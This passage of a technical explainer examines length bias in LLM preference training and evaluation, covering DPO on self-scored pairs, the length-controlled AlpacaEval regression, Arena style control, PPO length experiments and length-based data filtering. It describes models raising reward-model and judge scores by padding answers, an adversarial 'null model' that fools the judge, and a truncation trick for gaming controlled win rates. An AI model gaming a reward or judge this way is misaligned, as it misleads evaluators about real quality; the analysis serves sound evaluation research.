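| Second | 3,964 pairs scored by the first model | 1,552 | +42% |
| Third | 6,942 pairs scored by the second model | 2,552 | +64% |

Answers became 2.3 times as long over two rounds of self-scored training, with a larger percentage increase in the second round than in the first. If the reported lengths are in characters, the third model's answers average around 400 words. The prompts did not require answers this long. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how long a suitable answer to each of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts would be, it chose one paragraph or less for 96% of them and three paragraphs or more for only one.

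The paper acknowledges that length may have contributed to the measured improvement. The scoring instructions called for a comprehensive answer but no extraneous information, so the wording alone is not an obvious cause.

This is not a clean case of rejection-sampled fine-tuning, because the rejected answers took part in the training. The method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

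loss = −log σ( β · [ g(y⁺) − g(y⁻) ] )

where y⁺ and y⁻ are again the preferred and rejected answers, and β is a constant that controls how far the model moves from its starting point. For any answer y, g(y) is the log of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. The loss can fall because the preferred answer becomes more likely or because the rejected one becomes less likely. If the rejected answers tend to be short, making them less likely also teaches the model not to stop early.

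The loss depends only on the difference between g(y⁺) and g(y⁻), so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely. The loss is the same with g(y⁺) = −2 and g(y⁻) = −5 as with +3 and 0, although in the first case the preferred answer is about seven times less likely than it was at the start. When both answers lose probability, other answers must gain it. Gui and colleagues observed this with IPO, a close relative of DPO, and found that the probability tended to go to very long responses.

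Their experiments separate the effect of selection from the effect of training on pairs better than any others here. The reward model was apparently the DeBERTa that strongly favoured long answers in the tests by Fein and colleagues, but best-of-8 selection changed the average length only slightly. That fits DeBERTa's within-prompt correlation of 0.17 between reward and length on general instructions, which would add only about a quarter of a standard deviation to length. Models trained on pairs with DPO or IPO to a comparable win rate changed length much more, and some nearly doubled it.

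In one example, a user asks for a list of dirty words. A model trained with IPO on pairs declines in 55 words, while a model trained with Gui and colleagues' method, which extends the IPO loss with a supervised term for the best answer, declines in seven. Both models had win rates of around 85%.

Developers often track the estimated KL divergence from the starting model to measure how much training has changed it, but Gui and colleagues found large differences in answer length that this estimate did not reflect. Average length is much easier to measure and does not require access to the model's probabilities.

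*Self-Rewarding Language Models* also tried adding only answers with a perfect score to the supervised training data. With 11,254 such answers added, the new model won 29% of comparisons with the original supervised model and lost 30%. The paper doesn't report answer lengths for this run. Those lengths would have shown how much of the growth in length came from selecting answers and how much came from training against the rejected ones.

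## How length-controlled comparisons work

Researchers usually test a newly trained model by having a judge, a person or another language model, compare its answers with a baseline model's. The raw win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the new model's answer. This rate can't show whether training improved anything besides length, because the judge may prefer long answers as much as the reward model used to choose the training data.

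Language-model judges and reward models seem to share this preference. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 answer the same prompts in three styles (usual, concise and detailed) and scored the answers with ten widely used reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest, and a GPT-4 judge ranked the three styles in the same order. The detailed answers may well have been better, but if the reward models overrated them, the judge's ranking would not have revealed the error.

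Human judges also tend to choose longer answers. The documentation for AlpacaEval, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* listing, compares judges on pairs of answers that crowdworkers had also rated. When the lengths differed by more than 30 characters, people chose the longer answer 64% of the time and the GPT-4 judge chose it 68% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the human majority on 62.2% of pairs, while a single human matched it on only 65.7%.

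A length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. The best-known version is a correction to AlpacaEval that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024).

### The regression

The model under test answers each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and a judge compares each answer with a stored answer from a baseline model. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. The judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

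Dubois and colleagues explain each probability with a logistic regression that has three terms:

P(model wins) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + ψ · γₓ )

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve that turns score differences into probabilities in a reward model.

- **Model.** θ is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
- **Length.** ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference over the prompts. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts on this model vary with length.
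- **Instruction.** γₓ describes how hard prompt x is for the baseline, and ψ describes how much that affects the tested model's chances.

The tanh function flattens out near −1 and 1, so each further increase in length has a smaller effect. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets a value of 0.76. A second standard deviation adds only 0.20, and a third adds 0.03.

The calculation goes as follows:

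1. Collect the judge's probabilities for all 805 prompts.
2. Estimate the difficulty values γₓ from all the models on the leaderboard together, with ψ fixed at one.
3. Keep those values and fit θ, φ and ψ to the tested model's own results.
4. Set the length term to zero and compute a new probability for each prompt.
5. Average the new probabilities.

Step 3 minimises the usual logistic-regression loss, with a penalty on large coefficients to prevent overfitting. Each model gets its own fit, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the published scores of the others.

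The formula keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a win rate of 60% into 40%. Both depend on the length term being zero when the lengths are equal, which is why the formula divides ΔL by its standard deviation but doesn't subtract its average.

### A worked example

Take one prompt and leave out the instruction term. Suppose that θ is −0.1, so the judge would slightly prefer the baseline at equal length. The length coefficient φ is 0.6, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, which makes the tanh value 0.76. The regression predicts

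σ(−0.1 + 0.6 × 0.76) = σ(0.356) = 58.8%

With the length term set to zero, it predicts

σ(−0.1) = 47.5%

The model appears to beat the baseline, but the estimate is that it would narrowly lose if it wrote answers of the same length.

The win rates are averaged after σ is applied to each prompt, because σ is nonlinear. Suppose the instruction term adds 1 on the first prompt and subtracts 1 on the second. With the length term, the predicted win rates are 79.5% and 34.4%, which average 57.0%. Without it, they are 71.1% and 25.0%, which average 48.0%. The correction is therefore a little smaller than in the single-prompt case, although the length term is the same.

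### Tests of the method

Dubois and colleagues first checked whether a model could raise its score just by writing more. They asked several models to be as concise as possible, or to answer in as much detail as possible, and compared the win rates, which the table gives in percent.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Controlled, concise | Controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
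| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate depended heavily on whether it was asked for concise or detailed answers, and the correction removed about three quarters of that gap. It removed nearly all of Mixtral's gap but did less for the other three models. The older GPT-4 still gained 12 points from writing in detail, compared with 14 before the correction, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap in points grew slightly. However, all five gaps shrank as a proportion of the win rate. The remaining gaps could be length bias that the regression missed, or real information that the concise answers left out.

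The second test compared AlpacaEval's ranking of models with the ranking from people's votes on Chatbot Arena. Controlling for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

This suggests that AlpacaEval had come to reward length more than Chatbot Arena's voters did. The controlled score may still have some length bias, since those voters also favour longer answers. Dubois and colleagues say that they originally left length uncontrolled because people showed similar biases, but that developers competing on the leaderboard could then exploit length.

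The correction changed the rankings on that leaderboard. GPT-4's answers averaged 1,365 characters, below the baseline's 2,049, and its win rate rose from 23.6% to 38.1%. An open model from Snorkel that kept the best of 16 answers averaged 2,616 characters per answer, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

### AlpacaEval in 2026

These results are now mostly of historical interest. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the official leaderboard was last updated in December 2024, so it includes none of the leading models of 2025 or 2026. One of its top entries is a "null model", made adversarially to show that the judge can be fooled, which correcting for length does not prevent.

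The original judge is also no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists March 26, 2026 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-4 Turbo that AlpacaEval used. The baseline's answers still exist, but nobody can get new verdicts on them from that judge through the standard service. The project added GPT-4.1 as an alternative judge in August 2025, and OpenAI plans to retire that model on January 14, 2027.

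Win rates from different judges are not directly comparable. When Dubois and colleagues tried three judges, the ranking of five models stayed the same, but Mistral Large's win rate was 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus as judge and 45.5% when Mistral Large judged itself. After changing judges, evaluators therefore need to use the new judge on both old and new models before comparing them.

The method works with any judge, and researchers kept using it after the leaderboard stopped. Wizwand's *Preference Alignment on AlpacaEval weighted gpt4 turbo 2.0*, a collection of published results, has entries from January 2026 that give the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average answer length.

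### Comparing answers of matched length

Another approach is to compare answers whose lengths already match, so there is no need to estimate how they would compare at equal length. The simplest version splits the prompts into those where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, then averages the two win rates. Suppose a model writes the longer answer on 90% of the prompts and wins 60% of those, but wins only 30% of the rest. Its raw win rate is 57%, and its balanced win rate is 45%. The balanced rate has a large sampling error because half of its weight falls on the prompts where the model's answer is shorter, which would be only about 80 of AlpacaEval's 805.

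Dubois and colleagues compared this balanced win rate with their own method. They also tried dividing the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length, but the result is no longer a win rate.

| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Relative spread across concise, normal and detailed answers | Points gained by cutting bad answers short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
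| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The last column is about deliberate cheating, and the balanced win rate is far the easiest to cheat.

Hu and colleagues' method, AdapAlpaca, matches lengths by changing the baseline. It uses five sets of GPT-4 answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, each written to fit a different 200-word range, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. A judge compares each answer from the tested model with the GPT-4 answer in the same range. This helps models that write briefly. Tülu 2 70B, whose answers average 184 words, won 7.3% of comparisons with GPT-4's normal answers, which average 363 words, and 10.9% of comparisons with the length-matched answers.

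In one example, a prompt asks whether a tweet is offensive. The GPT-4 judge preferred a very long answer to a much shorter reference answer, while people preferred the reference. When the reference was about as long as the tested answer, the judge and the people agreed.

AdapAlpaca's matching is rough for short answers, because a 20-word answer and a 190-word answer fall in the same range. The reference answers may also be worse than what GPT-4 would normally write. If a question needs only 50 words, asking for 700 doesn't improve the answer, and a padded reference is easy to beat.

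Evaluators could also ask both models for answers of the same length, such as about 200 words. Both then have to leave things out, so the comparison tests how well each uses a fixed amount of space. But models differ in how closely they follow length requests, so evaluators still have to measure the answers' lengths, and no single target suits every prompt. The test also doesn't measure how much each model writes when nobody specifies a length, which is the behaviour that training changed. It would therefore complement a test of normal answers but couldn't replace one.

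### Style control in human votes

Leaderboards based on human votes use a similar regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added style to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the chatbots:

P(A beats B) = σ( strength of A − strength of B + c · Z )

where Z describes how the two answers differ in style and c is the weight that voters appear to give to the difference. There are four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The strengths that come out of the fit are the style-controlled ranking.

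For each feature, Z starts from the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula would treat these gaps as equal because both are 20 tokens. All models on the leaderboard also share the same weights, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model. Sharing the weights makes the estimate much more stable because it uses votes between all kinds of models. However, sharing them assumes that extra length helps every model equally, whether the model fills it with examples or repetition.

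LMSYS fitted the weights in three ways:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

Of the features, length has by far the largest effect. If the features are scaled to a standard deviation of one, as seems likely, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of the votes between equally strong models. Adding length to the regression reduces the weight on lists by almost three quarters, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

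Controlling for formatting as well as length changed some rankings further. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th with length controlled, and to 10th with both controlled. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 15th, and then to 18th.

Unlike AlpacaEval, this kind of ranking is still active. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists several changes to the regression. In August 2025 Arena made the version without style control the default for search, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it added terms for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats: voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Scale AI runs a similar leaderboard, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*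 describes controls for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

### Length as information

The main objection to length-controlled comparisons is that longer answers are often better because they contain more information. In the earlier example about the colour of the sky, the fuller answer also explains the sunset, and estimating its score at the shorter answer's length removes some of the credit for that explanation.

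Hu and colleagues give this objection a more formal shape. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer is the sum of two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the text adds beyond what the prompt already determines. On this account, length affects the win rate mostly through information mass.

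They tested desirability and information mass separately. To vary desirability, they prompted GPT-4 for answers that were biased, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail, while keeping the entropy about the same. The win rates fell well below the 50% that normal answers get against themselves. The win rate also fell below 50% when they pasted the same answer three times, which tripled the length without adding information. To vary information mass, they asked for concise or detailed answers, and the detailed ones won more often.

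The repeated answers are good evidence that the judge doesn't simply count words. The rest of the argument is weaker because entropy measures how much varied text an answer contains, not how useful that text is. A closing paragraph that restates the answer in new words also adds entropy, and Hu and colleagues want to stop models from gaining an advantage by inflating it. Their split shows that added length can make an answer better, but it can't separate useful text from padding that is hard to spot.

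They also asked people to judge GPT-4's answers, including a set generated with a "Quality Enhancement" prompt that asks for a detailed, relevant and logical response. They argue that length control makes AlpacaEval less faithful to human preferences.

| GPT-4's answers | People, normal reference | Length-controlled estimate | People, matched-length reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
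| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues compare the second column with the first and find gaps of 7 to 24 points, while the GPT-4 judge's raw win rates were within about 5 points of the human ones. However, a length-controlled estimate is supposed to predict votes on answers of the same length, rather than reproduce votes on answers of different lengths. The last column is closer to what it should predict, and the gaps from that column are about 6, 2 and 10 points.

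The 10-point gap still supports part of the objection. People preferred the Quality Enhancement answers even to references of similar length, but the length-controlled estimate showed no advantage. The references written to a word range may have been weak, which would make the matched figure too high. If they weren't, the regression removed part of a real quality difference along with the effect of length.

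The regression learns φ by comparing prompts on which the model wrote relatively long answers with prompts on which it wrote relatively short ones. A model may write more where it knows more, in which case it wins more often on those prompts because of its knowledge, but the regression attributes the wins to length. The instruction term corrects for this only partly, since it describes how hard a prompt is for the baseline. LMSYS warns of a similar problem with its own method. Writing out the reasoning for a hard question makes an answer both longer and better, and a regression on votes can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

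The best reply to the objection is that the two win rates measure different things. The raw rate includes any advantage a model gets because the judge likes its extra length, and the controlled rate is meant to remove that advantage. Testing whether a selection step taught a model to pad its answers therefore requires the controlled rate, even if it undervalues some answers. If the two rates agree, length probably explains little of the result. If they differ a lot, someone has to read the answers to see what the extra words contain.

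### When lengths barely overlap

The regression can estimate the effect of length only if the difference in length varies across prompts. This is a problem for the models that most need the correction, whose answers are almost always longer than the baseline's.

Suppose every answer is at least two standard deviations longer than the baseline's. The tanh value then lies between 0.96 and 1 on every prompt, so we can treat it as 0.98. A model term of −0.1 with a length coefficient of 0.6 predicts a raw win rate of 62.0%, and so does a model term of 0.488 with a length coefficient of zero. Both fit the data equally well, but the first gives a length-controlled win rate of 47.5% and the second gives 62.0%.

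Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on φ that makes the regression attribute results to the model term first and the remainder to length. In this example, the penalty leads to the second reading, and the correction would mostly disappear.

The penalty limits a form of cheating in which a developer keeps the answers that do well at about the baseline's length and cuts all the others to a few characters. Every bad result then coincides with a very short answer, so without the penalty the regression would attribute the bad results to length. In a test on GPT-4's answers, this method produced a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. With the penalty, the length-controlled rate was 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

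A plot of the length differences shows whether an estimate has this problem. If few prompts have answers of similar length, the length-controlled win rate depends mainly on the shape of the formula, and matched-length comparisons are safer.

### Other features of style

Setting the length term to zero does not correct for other features of style. A model that learned from its selected training data to use lists, bold headings and a confident tone keeps any advantage these give it with the judge. Dubois and colleagues point out that the same regression can include extra terms for such features if they can be measured.

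LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* controlled for emoji and emotional tone. Length again had by far the largest weight of the features reported, at 0.238 compared with 0.029 for headers. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for an appealing style, dropped in the ranking, and the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. The regression can't show whether a friendly tone should count as quality, just as it can't show whether length should.

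## How much of the quality gain is length

The share of a measured improvement that comes from length varies widely with the training method and the data. In reinforcement-learning experiments from 2023, longer answers accounted for about half to nearly all of the gain in reward. Correcting for length removed about half of the gain in win rate for one synthetic dataset, which its creators had filtered by reward score and length. When other researchers compared that dataset with their own, the same correction widened the gap between the two.

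### Gains in reward

Singhal and colleagues trained small Llama models with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, using their WebGPT, Stack and RLCD reward models. Average answer length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Reward rose as well. To find out how much of the rise came from something other than length, they calculated a non-length reward gain:

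1. Sort the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide.
2. In each bin, subtract the average reward before training from the average reward after it.
3. Average these differences over the bins, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

Suppose the average reward starts at 0 for short answers and 1 for long ones, and training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. If the average for each group also rises by 0.1 points, the overall average rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Only 0.1 of that 0.7-point rise, or 14%, is non-length gain.

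| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the total | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT figure is less certain because training lengthened the answers so much that few length bins contained answers from both before and after. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the run with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept the average length to 120 tokens. The share of the reward gain not explained by length rose to 15%, but the total gain fell from 0.82 to 0.20. Stack's non-length share is higher partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

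The calculation also attributes to length every benefit of a longer answer, including useful information. In one WebGPT example, a multiple-choice question asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but added several unnecessary sentences about glass, cups, salt and sand. The longer answer is both more accurate and padded, and a comparison within length bins can't show how much of the gain comes from each.

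PPO did not make answers longer when Singhal and colleagues used a reward model they had trained for harmlessness, whose scores had a within-prompt correlation with length of about −0.3.

### A reward for length alone

Next, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − | L/T − 1 |

where L is the answer's length and T is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is highest at the target and falls on either side of it. They also tried a method with no training at all, which samples eight answers from the starting model and keeps the longest.

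Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models compared the results with ordinary answers from the starting model on 500 prompts. The table gives win rates, with average token counts in brackets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length reward, no penalty for leaving the starting model | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
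| Longest of 8 | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the first two rows are indistinguishable. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons did not measurably outperform a formula based on length. This reflects badly on the reward models of 2023, although Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated annotators may favour long answers.

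The last two rows show that longer answers don't always win. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, the longest of eight was also longer than the length-trained model's answers, and its win rate was 12 points lower. In another PPO run on WebGPT, with rescaled rewards, answers averaged 128 tokens and still won 49% of comparisons with the 230-token answers from standard PPO.

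So training for length must have improved something else too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages repetitive text, so the model reaches the target length by writing more descriptive answers. Results on WebGPT and RLCD were poor without the penalty, which fits this explanation, but they did not test it directly.

Of these experiments, keeping the longest of eight answers is the closest to rejection sampling, and its results show no fixed relationship between length and win rate. On Stack, it made answers 23% longer and raised the win rate by seven points. On WebGPT and RLCD, it made them 41% and 98% longer without a measurable gain in win rate.

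The source of the extra length probably matters. The longest of eight samples from one model is often the one that rambled. Asking for detail leads a capable model to plan a fuller answer, which may be why GPT-4 Turbo gained so much from such a request in the tests by Dubois and colleagues.

The PPO results don't carry over directly to rejection sampling, because PPO can move a model well outside its original range of answers, while rejection sampling can only select from what the model already writes. On WebGPT, the average answer after PPO was much longer than even the longest of eight answers from the starting model. In the repeated best-of-n runs of Dong and colleagues, reward rose with very little increase in length, so length can't have been the main source of that gain.

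The longest-of-8 test is also limited because it measures the quality of the selected answers, not the answers of a model trained on them. A model trained on long answers might learn to plan for length, and its answers could then be better than the training samples, which just happened to be long.

### Training on the longest examples

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tested what a model learns from long examples. They took the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from the 52,000 in Alpaca and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them. They compared the result with models trained on three other datasets:

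- all of Alpaca
- AlpaGasus-1k, the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored highest for quality
- LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had collected and written by hand

GPT-4 judged answers to 1,030 new instructions. The model trained on the longest examples beat all three models it was compared with, including LIMA. It won 46.3% of its comparisons with LIMA and lost 28.3%. The comparison with the model trained on all of Alpaca is not quite fair, because that model trained for three passes on text cut to 512 tokens, while the models trained on 1,000 examples had 15 passes and a limit of 2,048 tokens.

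A better control is 1,000 examples chosen without regard to length. Zhao and colleagues ran this comparison for three source datasets, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge.

| Source dataset | Longest 1,000 wins | Tie | Random 1,000 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 72.1% | 18.0% | 9.9% |
| Evol-Instruct | 39.7% | 29.1% | 31.2% |
| OpenHermes | 84.3% | 10.4% | 5.3% |

The advantage of training on the longest examples rather than random ones is large for Alpaca and small for Evol-Instruct, which already has more complex instructions and longer responses. The advantage also looks smaller when a judge grades one answer at a time. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10, the model trained on the longest Alpaca examples scored 3.96, and the one trained on random Alpaca examples scored 3.74.

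### Tests at similar lengths

The model trained on the longest Alpaca examples also wrote longer answers than the models trained on AlpaGasus-1k or the full Alpaca dataset, so the judges' preference for longer answers could explain some of its wins. Zhao and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways.

They first prevented the two other models from stopping before 150 tokens, which made all three models' answers about the same length. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 still preferred the answers of the model trained on the longest examples. This is a weak test, since a model that must keep writing after it has finished its answer will probably produce filler.

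With Mistral 7B as the base model, they could instead control length through the prompt. They asked the model trained on all of Alpaca to write a given number of paragraphs, which brought its average to 197 tokens, compared with 184 for the model trained on the longest examples. For the comparison with AlpaGasus-1k, they told the model trained on the longest examples to use as few words as possible, giving averages of 158 and 143 tokens. The model trained on the longest examples won both comparisons according to both judges. This is stronger evidence, though only the average lengths are similar, and two answers to the same prompt may still differ a lot in length.

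The LIMA comparison needed no length adjustment because the two models' answers were already similar in length on these tests. But the win over LIMA did not hold for every base model, as LIMA came out ahead with Llama 2 13B.

Zhao and colleagues also asked people to compare answers to 100 prompts. In 425 votes, the model trained on the longest examples had a win rate of 71.0% against the one trained on all of Alpaca. The instructions told people not to vote for an answer only because of its length, but it is uncertain whether they followed them.

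Zhao and colleagues also evaluate the same models on AlpacaEval 2, but they report only raw win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, which are very low for models this small.

| Training data for Llama 2 7B | Raw win rate | Average answer, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 2.74% | 586 |
| LIMA | 2.74% | 1,360 |
| Longest 1,000 from Alpaca | 3.16% | 1,810 |
| The same 1,000, rewritten by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.00% | 1,732 |

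The first three rates are within sampling error of each other, even though the answers differ threefold in length. Rewriting the long examples almost doubled the win rate while making the answers slightly shorter, so length alone can't explain that improvement. Style may explain part of it, because the rewriting prompt suggested adding bullet points and adjusting the level of detail.

Doubling the output token limit made the answers about 27% longer but left the win rate of the model trained on the original long examples almost unchanged, at 3.11%. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that length has little influence on the benchmark. However, a higher limit affects only answers that reached the old one, and many of those were probably already failing to end properly.

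"Long Is More for Alignment" calls its analyses conclusive evidence that the judges' length bias does not explain its results. The analyses make it very unlikely that length explains everything, but they don't measure its share. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, where nobody judges a written answer, the longest examples and AlpaGasus-1k each improved the model by about one percentage point. Those tests depend heavily on what the model knew before fine-tuning, so they may miss the difference that the judges saw.

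### When long data is good data

These results support choosing long examples from Alpaca, but not the general rule that longer data is better. LIMA's training examples are more than twice as long as the longest 1,000 from Alpaca, but training Llama 2 7B on them gave worse results. GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored most of the long Alpaca examples at 3.5 out of 5, well below those in AlpaGasus-1k, so selecting by rated quality and selecting by token count produced almost entirely different datasets.

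A more plausible explanation is that most Alpaca responses are very short, averaging about 65 tokens, and the longest are among the few that develop an answer. Selecting the longest responses also changes the mix of prompts, because a long response usually belongs to an instruction that calls for one. The model therefore trains on different tasks as well as longer text.

If a dataset consists mostly of one-line answers, a reward model's preference for length may improve it, even though length is the wrong basis for choosing answers. In a dataset like PiKa, where the rejected answers are already nearly 5,000 characters long, there is much less reason to expect another few hundred to help.

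### Filtered data with and without length control

The Magpie datasets allow a direct comparison of raw and controlled gains. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model generated a request and then answered it. Repeating this produced the million examples of Magpie-Pro.

Their main filter removed repeated prompts and those that a language model had rated poor, then dropped responses with a reward score of −12 or less. From the remaining examples it kept the 300,000 with the longest responses. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on different versions of the data and tested it on AlpacaEval 2:

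| Training data | Examples | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered sample | 300,000 | 22.19% | 21.65% |
| All the data, unfiltered | 1 million | 23.93% | 24.16% |
| Main filter | 300,000 | 29.47% | 25.08% |
| Stricter filter on prompts, no length step | 338,000 | 25.12% | 24.85% |
| The same stricter filter, longest kept | 300,000 | 26.50% | 25.15% |

The main filter raised the raw win rate by 7.3 points over an unfiltered sample of the same size, but the length-controlled rate by only 3.4, so just under half of the gain remains after the correction. The gain also shrank for Magpie-Air, a companion dataset generated by an 8-billion-parameter model, from 2.3 points raw to 0.7 controlled.

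The main filter's 300,000 examples beat the full unfiltered million by 5.5 points in raw win rate. In controlled win rate they lead by 0.9 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points that Xu and colleagues report for the raw rates. The filter's main benefit may have been similar quality from less than a third of the data.

The last two rows differ only in whether the filter included a final step that kept the longest responses. That step discarded the shortest 11% of examples and added 1.4 points to the raw rate and 0.3 to the controlled rate. Both changes could be due to chance, but they are in the direction we would expect if the step mostly taught the model to write longer responses.

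None of these filters selected among answers to the same prompt. Magpie has one response per prompt, so dropping a response also drops its prompt. The reward threshold was only one of several conditions, and the scores don't show what it contributed.

For a later stage of training, Xu and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt, used the reward model ArmoRM to pick the best and worst, and trained on 100,000 such pairs with DPO. The raw win rate rose by 24.1 points, to 53.53%, and the length-controlled rate by 25.0, to 50.10%. Correcting for length removed none of the gain, so training on the reward model's choices probably did much more than lengthen the answers. But DPO, unlike rejection-sampled fine-tuning, also trains against the rejected answers, and the correction can miss length effects if a model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's.

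### PiKa and Magpie-Pro

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on PiKa's 30,000 examples and on the 300,000 filtered examples of Magpie-Pro. They scored both models with three judges:

| Judge | Magpie-Pro, raw | PiKa, raw | Magpie-Pro, controlled | PiKa, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.60% | 30.56% | 24.06% | 32.82% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 28.54% | 27.55% | 20.17% | 29.02% |
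| GPT-5 | 14.55% | 19.00% | 9.51% | 19.28% |

With GPT-4o as judge, PiKa's lead grows from 2 points to almost 9 after controlling for length. With GPT-4.1-mini, Magpie-Pro leads slightly on the raw rate but trails by about 9 points on the length-controlled rate. The Magpie-Pro model's answers are 28% longer, which raised its raw rates. Magpie-Pro's filter had kept the longest responses, which may be one reason for the extra length.

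PiKa's data came from best-of-n selection, but the two datasets also have different prompts and different models writing the answers, so the reward model may not explain the better controlled score. Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the answering model separately, with 10,000 training examples. They rewrote PiKa's prompts to be easier, once and then again, and in another run had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, instead of GPT-4o, answer the original prompts. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of the prompts from 1 to 10.

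| Prompts | Model that answered | Difficulty | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiKa | GPT-4o | 7.39 | 30.32% | 31.01% |
| PiKa, simplified once | GPT-4o | 3.64 | 17.84% | 24.36% |
| PiKa, simplified twice | GPT-4o | 2.91 | 14.95% | 21.86% |
| PiKa | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 7.39 | 16.27% | 14.59% |
| Magpie-Pro | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 2.65 | 16.89% | 15.42% |

Simplifying the prompts twice lowered the controlled win rate by 9.2 points, and changing the model that wrote the answers lowered it by 16.4. Either effect is larger than the controlled gap between the full datasets under GPT-4o, so either could explain that gap without any contribution from reward selection.

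Hard prompts apparently help only if the model that answers them is good enough. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the answers, PiKa's hard prompts did no better than Magpie-Pro's easy ones. All three judges come from OpenAI, as does GPT-4o, and they may favour a model that has learned GPT-4o's style.

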